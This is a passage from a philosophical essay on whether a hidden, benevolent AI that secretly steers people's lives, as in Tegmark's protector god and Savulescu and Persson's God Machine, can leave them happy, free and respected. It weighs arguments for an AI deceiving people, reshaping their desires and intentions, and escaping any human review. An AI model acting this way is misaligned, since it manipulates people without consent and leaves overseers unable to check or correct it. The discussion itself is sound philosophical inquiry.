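The case for hiding AI influence also assumes that people would feel less in control if they knew AI was helping them. Some research supports this. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a little help from a computer left people's sense of agency intact, but a lot of help lowered it, even though it got them closer to their goals. *Rethinking personhood and agency* discusses the possibility that sophisticated AI systems will make users feel less in control without reducing their actual control.

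Recent studies of writing suggest that AI's effect on people's sense of ownership depends on how the help works. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), people felt less ownership of what they wrote with ordinary ChatGPT than of what they wrote alone. Adding obstacles to the chatbot, such as a timer that delayed its answer, increased their sense of ownership. A version that asked for the user's own view before replying raised ownership ratings only a little on average, but it was the second most common choice when people named the version that had given them the greatest sense of ownership. Draxler and colleagues, cited in several papers including *Vibe Interventions*, found that people felt more ownership of generated text when they had more influence over it, but not when the system only personalized it.

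These experiments mostly changed people's feeling of control and their actual control together, since people who wait for a timer often write more themselves. They do show that people can know that an AI helped and still feel that the work is theirs. For a cleaner test of Tegmark's premise, researchers could give two groups identical help and tell only one about it.

The feeling of control can also rest on very little. One writer in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) said "I was obviously still in control of the piece", citing the few sentences they had deleted. They may well have been right, but Asimov's executive could have said much the same about ignoring the Machine. An AI that aimed only to produce this feeling could add extra sentences for the writer to delete.

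### From one session to a lifetime

No study has tested an illusion of control that lasts a lifetime or covers a whole population. The best evidence that a false feeling of control helps comes from people who held one false belief, about electric shocks, for part of a laboratory session. The benefits that lasted weeks or months came from studies that gave people real choices or visits.

Some evidence also suggests that the effects of a single deception fade. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a study in Singapore, people came to prefer the faces they had been led to think they chose, but the change lasted minutes rather than days or weeks. An AI would probably have to keep renewing the illusion, risking discovery each time.

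The experiments also make the wrong comparison, between people who feel in control and people who feel helpless. Someone who learned about the protector god wouldn't become helpless. She would still choose her job and friends, and would be right to feel in control of those choices. Secrecy protects only the part of the feeling that depends on not knowing about the AI, and nobody has measured how much good that part does.

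It is reasonable to believe that a false sense of control can sometimes calm people under stress. It is a much stronger claim that this feeling would make a whole population happier for life, by enough to outweigh the suffering the AI allows in order to stay hidden. Even if it did, some people would object to happiness that depends on a false belief.

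## What the feeling of control is worth when it is false

Someone who objects to happiness that depends on a false belief may mean that deceiving people is wrong. She may also mean that the false belief makes life worse for the person who holds it, even if he never finds out. This second complaint, which is about well-being, is harder to defend because that person hasn't noticed anything wrong.

### A novelist with a secret helper

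Suppose Ruth publishes nine novels over forty years. She enjoys writing them, thousands of people love them, and she dies at eighty believing that she owes her career to talent and hard work. In fact, an AI helped her in secret. How much this matters probably depends on what it did:

- It only removed bad luck. The editor who discovered her would have been off sick that week, and the AI kept him healthy.
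- It chose her readers. It put each book in front of the people most likely to love it, but left their opinions alone.
- It improved her drafts. Each night it changed a few sentences, so subtly that the next morning she took them for her own.
- It shaped her wish to write. At fifteen she meant to become a vet, but the AI kept sending the right novels and the right praise her way.

Ruth feels equally in control in every version. Whether her life is equally good depends on what makes a life good.

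### Four accounts of well-being

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) sorts theories of what makes a life go well into three kinds. Under hedonism, the best life for someone is the happiest one, and only how her experiences feel to her counts. Under desire theories, her life goes well if she gets what she wants. Parfit thinks only desires about her own life should count, and that what matters is whether they really come true, whatever she believes. Under objective list theories, some things are good or bad for her whether or not she wants them. The good things might include knowledge and the development of one's abilities.

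The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that there is room for a fourth account of well-being, because people make judgments about their lives as well as feeling pleasure and wanting things. The philosopher Wayne Sumner developed an account of this kind, in which being satisfied with your life counts as well-being only if you are properly informed about it and formed your values autonomously, rather than through something like indoctrination.

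The four accounts give roughly these verdicts on Ruth, with achievement standing for the objective list:

| What the AI did | Pleasure | Desires | Achievement | Informed satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed bad luck | No loss | Little loss | Little loss | Probably no loss |
| Chose her readers | No loss | Depends on what she wanted | Books intact, popularity less so | Depends on her reaction |
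| Improved her drafts | No loss | Loss if she wanted to write every word | Some loss | Probably a loss |
| Shaped her wish to write | No loss | Perhaps none | No loss | Depends on what autonomy requires |

On the desire account, whether hidden help makes someone's life worse depends on what that person wanted from a career. If Ruth wanted readers to love her books, her desire was fulfilled. If she wanted every sentence to be hers, the AI that edited her drafts frustrated that desire, and Parfit would count this against her life even though she never knew. He gives the example of an exiled father who wants above all to be a good parent. His children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, and on the desire account this makes his own life worse, although he never hears about it.

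The desire account is surprisingly favourable to the AI that shaped Ruth's wish to write. In a similar case from Parfit, someone injects you with an addictive drug and keeps you supplied for the rest of your life. You wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which is neither pleasant nor painful. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, this person would have done you a favour. Parfit thinks this is implausible, and suggests counting only preferences about your life as a whole, such as a preference never to have become an addict. But Ruth is glad to be a novelist, and might well stay glad if she learned why she became one, so Parfit's revision doesn't explain what, if anything, was wrong with shaping her wish to write.

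The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that results in a product. Requiring competence excludes results that come from luck alone. *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) gives the example of winning the lottery, which is extremely hard to do but takes no skill. Not all luck spoils an achievement, though. If the wind blows an archer's bad shot onto the target, she hasn't achieved much, but if the wind happens to drop just before a good shot, the hit is still her achievement. An AI that keeps an editor healthy is like the wind dropping, because what the editor achieves is still the editor's own.

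The AI that chose Ruth's readers didn't change her books, but she deserves less credit for their popularity than she thinks. The AI that improved her drafts contributed to the books themselves. Human editors do this too, and few people would deny that an edited novel is an achievement. But Ruth doesn't know how much the AI contributed, and it could be anything from a few commas to most of what readers loved.

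Shaping her wish to write doesn't reduce her achievement, since the books were just as hard to write and she wrote them just as well. But Parfit includes manipulation and deception among the things that might be bad for people. Someone who accepts both lists would have to weigh her nine good novels against the manipulation in her childhood, and neither list shows how much each item should count.

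### Asking her afterwards

Sumner's account has the attraction of letting Ruth decide. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, explains how it handles the well-known case of the deceived businessman. He dies happy, believing his family loves him and his community respects him, but they are all pretending. Sumner denies that this happiness counts as well-being. Yet if the businessman had learned the truth, he could have decided either that his life had been a farce or that it had been great anyway, and Sumner thinks there is no right answer.

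Ruth would probably laugh if she learned about the editor's health, but she might be crushed to learn about the sentences, especially if a critic had once quoted one. She dies without hearing about either, so the AI has to guess how she would have reacted, and a wrong guess would never be discovered.

Petersen has a good objection to Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed. Suppose a man points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away, and you don't know that the gun was a toy. Your terror depended on a false belief, so by this requirement it didn't lower your well-being, which seems wrong. A hidden AI would make this problem much bigger. If the AI would never allow an accidental nuclear war, people who lie awake worrying about one are also mistaken, and their fear wouldn't count either. Sumner could discount false happiness without discounting false misery, but he would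 need to explain why they differ.

Petersen also wonders whether we would see the businessman differently if he had preferred not to know. Some people might prefer not to know about a hidden AI, though it couldn't ask them without revealing itself.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of the pleasure account in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. Inside, you would believe it was all real. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. If nothing mattered except how life feels, refusing would be strange, so many philosophers concluded that the pleasure account is false.

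Later experiments make that conclusion less secure. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a 2012 survey in which 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) chose reality in Nozick's scenario. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who chose reality gave reasons that ignored the rules of the thought experiment, such as the worry that the machine might break down.

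The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in an experiment published in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. When students were told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose reality. When they were told they were really in a maximum security prison, 13% did, and when they were told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this kind of preference status quo bias when it is irrational.

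Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that only 24 students answered each version, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one person. The results also don't show that people place no value on reality. If the students were biased towards the life they knew, it is striking that about half would still give it up for a reality they had heard nothing about.

Weijers tried to design a fairer test. His students had to decide what was best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, so that neither option was the status quo. This time, 55% chose the machine. Weijers concluded that the revised scenario is not strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter.

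A change of wording in Weijers's surveys comes close to testing what a false sense of control is worth. In a 2011 version, people inside the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 students (60%) chose it for the stranger. In the 2012 version, people only *felt* as if they made autonomous decisions, and 55% of students chose it. This is weak evidence, because the difference could easily be chance and the two groups answered a year apart. But it gives little support to the idea that people care a great deal whether a feeling of control is true.

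Other philosophers have proposed comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in the machine. In a study by Rowland (2017), more than 90% of people said a stranger should choose the real one. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the study didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. Someone who thinks reality probably doesn't matter may also choose the real life just in case, because they lose nothing by doing so (the "freebie" problem). The comparison can therefore show that people give reality some weight, but not how much. Anyone defending a hidden AI needs to know how much, because Tegmark's case for secrecy is that people get more happiness in exchange for knowing less of the truth.

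### What stays real under a hidden AI

Ruth's life differs from life in the machine in ways that support the case for the hidden AI. Her books exist, and a real person on a train is crying over the last chapter of one. Her friends are real people who like her. She also did much of the work, even in the version where the AI improved her drafts.

Much of people's reluctance to plug in seems to come from not wanting to leave their family and friends. In a later online survey, Weijers asked 140 people whether accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them, and 42% said yes. Another 101 people answered a version in which all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% said yes. People don't have to give up their families to live with a hidden AI, so those who would refuse the machine needn't object to the AI for the same reason.

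Ruth is also better off than the deceived businessman, because she is mainly wrong about why things happened, while he was wrong about whether anyone loved him. But when the AI edits her drafts, she is wrong about her own talent as well, and that probably matters more to a novelist than being wrong about why an editor was at his desk.

### Luck has no plan for you

A defender of the hidden AI can also say that people don't see most of what made their lives possible. Without any AI, Ruth's career would still have depended on her parents' bookshelves and an editor's health. Few people would think her life was worse because she couldn't list these causes. If an AI, rather than chance, kept the editor healthy, he still read the same manuscript and she had the same career. She felt no loss, and it is hard to say what she lost.

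In a comment on the blog post *confusing welfare and happiness* (2009), one of the researchers whom the post criticises argued more generally that if people mock you and you never notice, and it never affects your experience even indirectly, it doesn't make your life go worse "for you". Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), agrees that nothing can improve or harm a life without affecting the person's experience. But he points out that people who learn that their achievements were an elaborate deception tend to feel hurt and angry. This makes sense only if they cared how things really were. Ruth may have cared just as much, even though she never finds out and so never gets angry.

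The defender's comparison with luck fails because luck isn't directed at a goal. If the editor had rejected Ruth's manuscript, an AI determined to make her a successful novelist would have arranged a second editor, whereas luck alone would not have guaranteed her one. If she had become lazy, the AI would have improved more of her sentences, and if critics had turned against her, it would have found her kinder ones. Her success would then have depended very little on what she did, like the result of the executive's rebellion in Asimov's story.

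However, a plan isn't bad for someone just because it is a plan. A father may drive his daughter to every swimming race because he wants her to win, and she still earns her medals. She wouldn't earn them if he paid the other swimmers to slow down. Ruth's well-being seems to depend most on whether the AI would have let her fail. If it kept one editor healthy and then left her alone, it took almost nothing from her. If it guaranteed her success, it took away most of the achievement, although she would have felt just as proud. Whether she was free under such an AI is a separate question from whether her life went well.

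### Purpose when an AI could do everything better

A superintelligence could presumably have written better novels than Ruth's in a few seconds. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would give life meaning if AI went well and nobody needed human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom worries less about people losing their jobs than about what he calls "deep redundancy". For example, people wouldn't need to exercise if tiny robots could train their bodies while they slept, or to study if an AI could edit knowledge into their brains. The Independent quotes Bostrom suggesting that parents might slightly harm their children whenever they looked after them themselves.

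This is close to the loss of meaning that Tegmark's protector god hides to prevent, but Bostrom looks for remedies that don't require secrecy. One is "artificial purpose", where people take on challenges that nobody needs them to meet, as climbers do on Everest. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* mentions another, the "gift of purpose", which comes from a friend who needs you in particular to do something. Ruth could know that an AI writes better than she does and still write a book for her daughter, who wants one written by her mother.

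Some people would find this hollow. Hammerton notes that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and people whose efforts are redundant can't do that. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible, but says Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories or show how to weigh the pleasures of such a life against any meaning it lacks.

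Secrecy avoids the problem for some people. A doctor who spends thirty years finding a cure under the protector god has work that matters, because the AI withholds its own cure. But she wanted her patients to live, and the AI let them die for thirty years while she looked. If she learned this, she would probably be horrified, not grateful for the sense of purpose. Ruth mostly wanted to write, and could have kept writing even if she had known about the AI. So secrecy best preserves the purpose of people whose work is urgent, who would also most want the AI to reveal itself.

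## Whether people are free under an overseer they do not know of

Ruth could have lived well without being free. Whether she was free depends on what the AI did to her choices, and perhaps also on what it could have done. Philosophers have debated both points in discussing Savulescu and Persson's God Machine.

The debate began with a disagreement over biomedical ways of making people behave better, such as drugs that increase sympathy. Savulescu and Persson wanted scientists to look for them. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) objected that such methods might take away people's freedom to do wrong. He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man able to stand, "though free to fall". Without that freedom, Harris argued, goodness isn't a choice, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". Savulescu and Persson replied that sympathetic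 people aren't less free than callous ones. They then imagined a machine that really would take away the freedom to fall, and asked what would be so bad about it.

### The God Machine

In *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson imagine that by 2050 scientists can modify human embryos so that machines can read and control single neurons from outside. The God Machine uses this to monitor everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and it can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. When someone intends to commit a murder and is certain to go through with it, the machine intervenes and he "changes his mind". He feels revulsion at killing an innocent person and attributes this to his moral education.

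The machine ignores minor wrongs such as small lies, but the limit differs between versions. In the 2012 version, people disagree about whether it should also stop adultery and cheating in exams. The machine settles the question itself by stopping only acts that would send someone to prison, and the prisons close. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) give murder, torture and rape as examples of what it stops. They say it would leave petty larceny and tax evasion alone, although people can go to prison for both. They set this limit because they consider interfering with someone's freedom bad in itself, so only a greater harm can justify it.

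The God Machine is also less secret than the protector god. People in Savulescu and Persson's original story know that it exists and suspect that it intervenes, but nobody knows how often. Knowing about it gives them some choices. Those who prize complete freedom take extra classes and therapy to lose their evil intentions, so that the machine never needs to intervene. Savulescu and Persson also suggest that people could choose to be connected, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, and that children could decide when they grew up whether to stay connected. They admit that criminals probably wouldn't volunteer, so ending serious crime would mean connecting some people against their will.

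If people had never heard of the AI overseeing them, they couldn't volunteer for it, disconnect from it or take a class to avoid its attention. A defence of the God Machine therefore doesn't automatically apply to a hidden machine. But the main argument that people would still be free doesn't require them to know about the machine, and it is easiest to make when they don't.

### The locked room

In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined a man in a room with someone he wants to talk to. The door is locked, but the man doesn't know this, and he stays because he is enjoying the conversation. Locke thought the man stays voluntarily but "has not freedom to be gone". Harris (2016) uses this passage against the God Machine in *Moral Blindness*.

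Persson and Savulescu think the man stays freely as well as voluntarily. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The man doesn't know about the lock, so it plays no part in his thinking. He stays for the same reasons he would have if the door were open.
2. If he would stay freely with the door open, he also stays freely with it locked.
3. The same could be true of a lock inside someone's head. Suppose a woman's brain contains a mechanism that would force her to do the right thing, but only if she were about to decide to do wrong. She decides to do right without its help, and it never operates. (Persson and Savulescu base this case on a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.)
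4. She deserves as much praise as someone without the mechanism, because responsibility depends on what actually led to her decision and not on what would have happened otherwise.
5. The God Machine gives everyone a mechanism like hers. Anyone who behaves decently without its help is therefore acting freely.

In step 4, Persson and Savulescu reject the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people act freely and responsibly only if they could have done something else. Harris replied that giving up this principle would also mean giving up "ought implies can", the idea that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Persson and Savulescu have a good answer, which is that the man in the room might have a duty to stay, and he can do that even though he can't do anything else. They don't claim that he ought to leave when he can't.

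Persson and Savulescu offer a second version of the locked room, which is less convincing. The man doesn't know whether the door is locked. He could check, but he doesn't because he wants to stay anyway. They find it peculiar to say that his freedom in staying depends on something he freely chose not to find out. But things often depend on facts that people choose not to find out. If a woman freely decides not to look at her bank balance, whether she can afford a holiday still depends on it.

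Distinguishing acting freely from being free to act differently resolves much of the disagreement. The man can stay freely without being free to leave. Persson and Savulescu accept that the woman with the mechanism isn't free to decide to do wrong, so the remaining dispute is whether losing an option matters if you never try to use it.

Harris argues that people lose something when an option is secretly taken away, even if they never try to use it. In his first example, officials cancel a person's passport without telling them, and the person never tries to travel. In the second, the God Machine replaces a dying patient's hoard of painkillers with sugar pills. The patient, who found it reassuring to have a way to end their life, dies naturally without taking them. In the third, it erases Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and he never has occasion to speak it again. Harris is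 probably right that all three people have lost something. But travel, a say in one's own death and knowledge of Italian are all worth having, whereas Persson and Savulescu think the freedom to torture a child has almost no value compared with the harm to the child.

How much freedom people lose under a hidden overseer depends largely on which options it takes away. Nobody chooses an accidental nuclear war, so an AI that prevents one hasn't taken away anybody's choice. Tegmark's Gatekeeper does take away a choice, because it stops some researchers from building a superintelligence, which they badly want to do and keep attempting. An AI could also quietly rule out certain careers, marriages or governments. People might feel equally free in all these cases, so they couldn't judge from that feeling how much freedom they had lost.

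### When the machine acts

The locked-room argument applies only when the machine does not intervene. Suppose the God Machine also stops drunk driving, and three men take taxis home from bars. The first lives in a country without the machine. The second lives under it, but he thinks of his children and calls a taxi without its help. The third reaches for his car keys, and the machine changes his mind.

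Persson and Savulescu would say that the second man acts as freely as the first, because the same kind of reasoning led to his decision. But if freedom depends on what actually causes a decision, the third man doesn't act freely, because the machine caused his decision. By this principle, people can be free under an overseer that never intervenes, but they aren't free when it causes their decisions.

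In their 2012 article, Savulescu and Persson accept that the would-be murderer feels completely free but isn't, and that the machine subjects people to an alien will. They think this loss of freedom is worth accepting because nobody becomes the victim of a terrible crime. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments, quotes DeGrazia's view that moral behaviour is extremely important "independently of how free it is", and reports Bronstein's doubts about giving up human autonomy on a large scale for the sake of moral perfection.

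Frankfurt's mechanism can therefore be used to defend a hidden AI only if the AI is idle most of the time. The God Machine seldom has to act, because moral enhancement has made evil intentions rare in its world. The protector god seems to intervene much more often, since it puts ideas into inventors' dreams and arranges lucky accidents. Some of these interventions still let people make their own decisions. If it drains a drunk man's car battery, he decides for himself to call a taxi. But if it plants a thought or changes an intention, it is part of what actually causes the decision, and Frankfurt's argument no longer helps.

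The second and third men would also have trouble telling which of them had changed his own mind. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, argues that people living under the machine seem unable to know when anyone deserves praise for not committing a terrible act. Without the machine, Young writes, people deserve praise for holding back because they are aware that they could have done otherwise. If the machine were secret, people could go on praising each other as usual, but they would praise the third man as warmly as the second, and he too would be proud of himself.

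Young also questions whether it makes sense to replace an intention in this way, given how intentions relate to beliefs and desires. Suppose a man plans to poison his brother because he wants an inheritance and believes his brother's death will get it for him. If the machine removes only the intention, the desire and the belief remain, and he may soon form the same plan again. If it makes him forget the whole thing, as Persson and Savulescu suggest it might, he still wants the money. To give him a lasting revulsion at the idea, the machine would probably have to change how he feels about his brother, money or killing.

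A sufficiently powerful machine could presumably do all that, so the difficulty doesn't prove that the God Machine is impossible. But although changing one decision in a few nanoseconds sounds like a small intrusion, a lasting change might require rewriting much of someone's character.

The defence has another limit that matters even more for the protector god. Savulescu and Persson justify the machine by the harm it prevents to other people, quoting John Stuart Mill in support. Mill held that society may use power over someone against his will only to stop him harming others, not for his own good. This might justify stopping the drunk man, who could kill someone on the way home, but steering a fifteen-year-old towards writing novels because she will enjoy it is paternalism and needs a different defence.

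### Who reviews the machine

Harris also objected that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from minor wrongs, and that some lessons are not worth the harm. They cite Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes parents tormenting their small daughter and asks why anyone should learn about good and evil if it takes such suffering. This reply seems good for murder and torture but weaker for an AI that also protects people from bad investments and bad boyfriends, where the mistake often hurts the person who makes it.

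Harris compares life under the machine to selling yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu say it is more like living under laws, which restrict people without making them slaves. But they concede that people can break a law if they are prepared to risk punishment, while the machine makes the forbidden act impossible.

This difference is more important than Savulescu and Persson allow, because laws can be wrong. In the United States in the 1850s, people could go to prison for hiding an escaped slave, and some did it anyway. A machine that took its list of crimes from the law would have stopped them all. Savulescu and Persson would surely not want that, and they could say that hiding a slave isn't grossly immoral. But then someone has to decide which crimes are grossly immoral, and be able to correct the list when it is wrong.

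In the 2012 story, the machine decides where to draw the line. Harris asked how anyone could regulate, challenge or even review the machine, as people can with a government in a liberal democracy. Persson and Savulescu answered in 2016 that an elected assembly could review it regularly. The assembly would settle borderline cases, and if some permitted wrong became common, the case for preventing it would get stronger. But killing and torturing innocent people without their consent would be on a permanent blacklist, and other kinds of act would be on a permanent whitelist. If members were about to move something off either list, the machine would stop them. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracies make terrible mistakes, citing Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

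Many constitutions also protect some rights from being changed by an ordinary vote, but a legislator who fails to amend a constitution knows she has failed and can keep arguing. Suppose the assembly is debating whether shooting down a hijacked airliner counts as killing the innocent passengers. If the machine treats this as an attempt to change the blacklist, it may alter the members' minds, and they will think they reached agreement themselves. They therefore couldn't rely on their own unanimous vote as evidence that the list was right.

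The assembly would also need to know what the machine had been doing. In the original story, nobody knows how often it intervenes, and the people whose minds it has changed are the least likely to complain, because they think they changed their minds themselves. If it mistook a man's violent fantasy for a plan and took away his interest in writing thrillers, he would never appeal. The assembly might have to depend on the machine's own records. Even this much review requires people to know that the machine exists, so no assembly could oversee a fully hidden AI.

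Harris later argued in *Moral Blindness* that a God Machine would have to think for itself, and so might reach any conclusion. It could decide that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation and, with no one reviewing its decisions, engineer all future children to be born without either. These children wouldn't know what they were missing, so Harris thinks Persson and Savulescu would, by their own reasoning, have to count them as no less free.

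Persson and Savulescu had already considered the worry that the machine might malfunction, and compared the machine with God. They point out that billions of people are comfortable with a God who reads every mind yet allows people to torture children, and suggest that a machine that prevented this might be more reliable. The comparison may show that believers who object to the machine are inconsistent, but it does little to show that the machine is safe. Harris's blind children are far-fetched, but they illustrate a real problem. People who can't tell that a machine has interfered with them also can't tell when it has started to interfere badly.

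### A kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, thinks that even an idle machine makes people unfree. He argues that freedom depends on who has power over whom, as well as on which options a person has. He borrows an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a master could wreck any of his slave's plans but happens to be benevolent and never interferes. Pettit thinks most people would still say that the slave isn't free.

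The God Machine has the same kind of power. It uses its techniques only on people with murderous intentions, but it could use them on anyone, for any purpose. Frankfurt's mechanism doesn't answer this objection, which applies even when a person's decisions have ordinary causes, as the slave's do.

Sparrow concludes that the God Machine takes away people's freedom "altogether", which seems too strong. Pettit's definition of domination, which Sparrow (2023) quotes in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, allows for degrees. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. A machine that was physically unable to interfere with anything except murderous intentions would dominate people only in that small area. Sparrow's objection applies because the God Machine could interfere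 with much more than it is instructed to.

Pettit calls interference arbitrary if the person with the power can choose it at will, without having to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. By this definition, a democracy can tax people and lock up burglars without being their master, because citizens can challenge its decisions and it has to respond.

Sparrow argues that an AI people can't challenge is their master even if it reliably serves their interests, just as a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only if people could resist it. A government has to justify itself to its citizens, who can overthrow it if they aren't convinced, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that resisted.

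A defender might reply that the AI's designers could make it incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow admits that this possibility pushes intuitions about liberty "to their limits". He thinks people would be free only if the AI *could not* act against humanity's interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous, because it might understand people's interests differently than they do.

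Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, who would have the power to interfere in everyone's choices and whom nobody could remove from power. God's perfect goodness wouldn't prevent this from being domination, since Pettit holds that people who impose their own view of your interests dominate you even if they mean well. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects this to surprise many people who find Pettit's theory appealing, and suggests that being dominated by a friendly AI might not be so bad.

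Some of Pettit's followers might accept the conclusion about God, but Luck still gives some reason to doubt that having a master is always bad. There are at least two reasons to want the power to challenge whoever rules you. One is protection, in case the ruler is mistaken or stops being kind. The other is standing, because many people would resent living by someone else's permission even if that person never refused them anything. A perfectly reliable AI would remove the need for protection, and people disagree about how much standing matters by itself. But people under a hidden AI cannot know that it is reliable, so they can't conclude that they don't need protection.

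Secrecy removes some of what is bad about having a master. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects humans to fail it with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. People who didn't know the AI existed would not fear it or try to please it. But the test assumes that people have a fairly accurate idea of their own status. A slave who didn't know he had an owner would pass it, even though his owner could still sell him.

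Revealing the AI wouldn't necessarily free people either. If they knew about it but couldn't refuse it or switch it off, it would still be a master by Pettit's definition, and they might be more anxious than before. They could object, but that would help only if the AI or its makers had to give way.

An AI that follows people's interests as they judge them would still have to decide whether to stay hidden. People can't judge that question because they don't know the AI is overseeing them, so the AI can only guess what they would say.

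## Acting for people's own good without their consent

Emergency doctors also have to guess what people would say. When an unconscious woman needs a blood transfusion, they give it to her on the assumption that she would agree, and hardly anyone thinks they have wronged her. A hidden AI would make similar guesses about people who are conscious. Whether it may act on those guesses depends partly on when anyone may help another person without asking, and on whether something weaker than explicit agreement can count as consent.

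### Hard and soft paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin counts interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy as paternalism if she hasn't consented and the only motive is her own good. The interference need not go against her wishes. She may have none because she doesn't know what is happening, so the definition covers people who have never heard of the AI.

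Paternalism doesn't cover everything the AI would do for people. Dworkin is unsure whether a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from her suicidal husband interferes with his liberty at all. An AI that keeps Ruth's editor healthy interferes with Ruth's liberty even less, but steering her towards writing at fifteen is a much clearer case of interference.

Philosophers often use an example from John Stuart Mill to explain how far paternalism may go. A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. In Dworkin's version, he speaks only Japanese, so nobody nearby can warn him. A soft paternalist, in the philosopher Joel Feinberg's sense, would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, then let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

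Soft paternalism is difficult for a hidden AI because it normally requires a conversation. If a man who reads Japanese is about to cross an unsafe bridge, the AI could leave a warning sign in Japanese where he will see it. He would then know about the danger but not who put the sign there, so the secrecy does him very little harm. But a sign couldn't convey everything an AI knows. If the AI foresees that a marriage will make two people miserable, it can't convince them without explaining how it knows.

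Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If a motorcyclist cares more about safety than comfort but can't be bothered with a helmet, forcing him to wear one serves his own aim. If he would rather feel the wind in his hair, forcing him overrides what he wants. Tegmark's AI tries to make people as happy as possible, so it would have to override anyone with other priorities. For example, a novelist willing to be unhappy for ten years to write one great book might instead get ten pleasant years and a decent book.

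### If the AI really does know best

Mill thought that people usually know their own good better than anyone who wants to interfere. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* finds two arguments in Mill, one about results and one about the absolute value of free choice. The argument about results supports only a presumption against interfering, because sometimes the outsider does know better. A strict ban on paternalism still makes sense if nobody can tell in advance when that is. Governments aren't very good at telling, but a superintelligence that had read someone's messages for thirty years might be, and Mill's presumption would then be much weaker.

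Other objections apply even if the AI is never wrong. The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong, in different ways, trace the wrong of paternalism to a lack of respect for someone's judgment. A defender of the AI can answer that true beliefs aren't insulting, and that everyone is a poor judge compared with a superintelligence. But people don't have to decide well to be entitled to decide. A woman's sister might be a much better judge of men and is free to tell her so, but she isn't entitled to secretly frighten off the boyfriends. In *The Right to Lie*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1986) finds this idea in Kant. In his ideal community, she writes, poor judgment doesn't disqualify anyone from citizenship. If you think someone is making a mistake, you may argue with her but not trick or force her.

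Deciding for oneself may also be good for people. Mill thought that a person's own way of arranging his life was best "because it is his own mode". David Enoch holds that an autonomous life is better, other things being equal, because it is autonomous. This gives the AI a reason to leave people alone, but not always a decisive one. If a young man is about to take a drug that will destroy his mind, stopping him takes away one decision but preserves all his later ones. Anyone who wants to rule out paternalism completely needs a stronger reason. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes one possibility, a right of autonomy that the paternalist violates even when the results are good.

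Sarah Conly thinks philosophers have valued autonomy too highly. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she argues that people make predictable mistakes about how to reach their own goals, and that the law should sometimes force them to do what serves those goals, for instance by banning cigarettes. This is a good argument. Most smokers want long lives and many have tried to quit, so respect for them may not require keeping cigarettes on sale. An AI would also remove the common worry that legislators would misjudge what people want. But Conly defends laws, which everybody can read. Someone could accept her argument and still want the AI to publish a list of what it was preventing.

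### What secrecy adds

A motorcyclist who hates the helmet law can campaign against it or move somewhere without one. If an AI secretly makes his motorcycle keep breaking down, he blames the carburettor and replaces parts. He can't argue against a policy he doesn't know exists. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry makes a similar point about lies. Coercion makes an option worse for whoever takes it, while a lie often makes the option harder to take without making it worse, and hides the difficulty from the person who faces it.

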